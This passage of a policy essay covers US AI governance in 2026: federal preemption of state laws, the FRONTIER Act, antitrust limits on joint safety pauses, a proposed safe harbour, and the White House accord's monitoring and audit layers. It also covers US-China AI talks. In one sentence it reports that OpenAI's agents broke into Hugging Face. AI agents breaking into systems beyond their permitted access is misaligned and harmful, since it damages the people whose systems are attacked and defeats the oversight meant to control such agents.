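Companies have a stake in whether federal law overrides state AI laws. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a panel in December that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the information they would need to do it. He thinks such conflicts hurt small firms most, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of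 this is extra tax revenue it expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, suggested that Congress could match the strongest state protections. In the example, a national rule of 60 days would give companies one standard without weakening any state's law. It would also make deregulation harder to pass off as a desire for consistency.

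The FRONTIER Act has moved towards setting a federal minimum that states can exceed. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on an earlier draft, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill introduced in July covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

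Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but their 56 senators will need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto what they pass. States may therefore act first. However, PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that governors of both parties want the federal government to handle national and international risks while states govern the uses of AI they already oversee. Under that division, the federal government would be responsible for catastrophic risks from frontier models, so a weak federal law could leave those risks with little regulation.

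So far, the states do not look much like those Brandeis described, because moving its headquarters does not exempt a company from a law that covers every model sold to a state's residents. Voters are another reason. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The federal government has pushed hardest for weaker rules, citing rivalry with China as one reason, but has mostly failed to get them.

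### When an agreement to be careful is illegal

Suppose the leading developers agreed, for safety, not to begin any larger training run for six months. American competition law prohibits agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay new products looks much like a cartel. Customers would wait longer for better models, and each company would face less pressure to cut prices. Anyone harmed could sue for three times the damage.

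Safety is a poor defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable, and left it to Congress to exempt industries where competition does harm.

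Many other kinds of cooperation are much safer legally. Courts weigh the benefits of joint research and common technical standards against any harm to competition, and a 1984 law limits the damages for joint research projects that companies report to the government. A company may also pause on its own, or slow down because a rival has, as long as the two companies have not agreed to do so. The restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms watch and respond to each other, might therefore be lawful even if a written agreement with the same effect would not be.

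Competition law gives developers another reason to call for mandatory rules, because it allows rivals to lobby together for a law that slows all of them down and to obey that law once Congress passes it.

There are good reasons not to exempt everything that companies call safety work from antitrust law. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay them. An agreement not to compete would let each company avoid the cost of cleaner cars without fear that another would offer them first. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could similarly use an exemption to agree to do as little testing as they could get away with.

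#### The proposed safe harbour

AI developers have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate on security threats without breaking competition law. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says these threats include model theft by Chinese groups, and distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a more capable one. The protection would help American developers keep their lead, but it would not necessarily let them agree to use that lead to slow down.

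The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, would require developers that use the safe harbour to release capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The institute hopes that American models would then replace Chinese ones. By April 2026, Chinese models accounted for more than 45% of weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models.

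The institute also mentions a case where open models helped with security. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, safeguards on the leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack. Its staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers.

The trade would make it harder for a few companies to keep prices high, and might weaken the race by reducing the reward for being first. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms are less likely to rush when the first mover keeps a smaller share of the market. But regular releases would also help rivals catch up, and in Armstrong's model, a leader has less room for caution when a rival is close behind. A published AI model can't be recalled, so the evaluators would be the main protection, and a promised release date would pressure them to approve a model in time.

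### Do safety rules protect the leading firms?

Large companies can afford lawyers and testing teams that small ones can't, so even a rule that applies equally to all companies may favor the large ones. Some of the best evidence comes from the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) studied more than 27,000 websites in *Privacy and Market Concentration*. A week after enforcement began in 2018, the websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration in that market rose by 17%. Overall, these effects had disappeared by the end of the year, but they lasted in advertising, which regulators examined most closely.

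The timing of the AI companies' warnings has also raised suspicion. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla report from September 2026 that put open-weight models only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. These cheaper models threaten the income of companies that were seeking money from the public. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, said that asking for a slower pace then was "very suspicious timing". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

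Loke believes the companies have both safety concerns and commercial worries, and von Thun says many of their views on safety are "very genuinely held". The two motives can't be distinguished by timing, because models were becoming more dangerous while cheap rivals were catching up.

It is more reliable to judge a rule by its content than by its supporters' motives. A law that makes the largest developers open their models to outside testers mostly burdens those developers. A ban on Chinese open-weight models would remove competitors to those developers, whether or not the models were dangerous. OpenAI reportedly supports tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, which could help national security but would also help OpenAI.

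The GDPR applied to small companies as well as large ones, but the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations would exempt most start-ups, which answers much of the objection about compliance costs. However, a small company could stay below the threshold and still make a dangerous model by distilling a larger one. According to the Manhattan Institute, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open Chinese models trail the best closed models by only 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The threshold would need to take account of what a model can do, as well as how much computation was used to train it.

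### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's preferred term for AI). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator then checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and is responsible for getting faults fixed.

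Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties. Regulators or investors might be able to take a company to court for deception if it publicly claimed to follow the accord but did not. The company would be punished for the false claim rather than for having a dangerous model, and it could avoid such a case by openly withdrawing from the accord.

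The accord has become more specific since October. On 3 December, administration officials and the six companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

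Anyone will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor by the deadline, but it will be much harder to tell whether the audit was any good. The government does not appoint the auditor, and the accord sets no common testing method. A company that can choose its auditor may choose a lenient one, as some banks did with their supervisors before 2008. Publishing the audits would help, as would having one auditor apply the same tests to two rival companies.

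Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may improve safety inside each company, but it does not limit how fast the companies race each other.

The signatories plan to meet regularly to develop standards, but discussing a slower pace at those meetings could be risky under competition law. This administration is unlikely to sue over meetings it encouraged, but a later administration or a private plaintiff could. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that informal approval by officials doesn't make an unlawful agreement lawful.

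### The dialogue with China

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical apart from the American use of "Super Intelligence". The statements commit the two countries to "exchange views" but set no limits on what developers may build.

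The talks went a little further in November, when the presidents met in Shenzhen. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

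On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve America's lead. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump gave no details of the guardrails' content, timing or application. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* says that China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough.

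The rivalry has continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the presidents' discussions, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) list these limits among the threats to the improved relationship. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American developers needed to keep their lead.

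None of these promises comes with inspections or penalties. The one about military operations would be especially hard to check, because an outsider can't see whether a person or a program approved an attack. "Involved" is also vague, because it covers an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets and may not have made much of a judgement.

The incident channel is easier to assess, at least after a failure. If a Chinese system caused serious damage abroad and Beijing had never warned Washington, the Americans would know the channel had not worked. Sending a warning also requires little sacrifice, so both governments could keep this promise while racing as hard as before.

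Shared testing could do more to build trust, because each country would learn how carefully the other checks its models. American officials can download many of China's best models and test them without permission, but China would need either access from the developer or an inspector that both governments trusted to test the leading closed American models.
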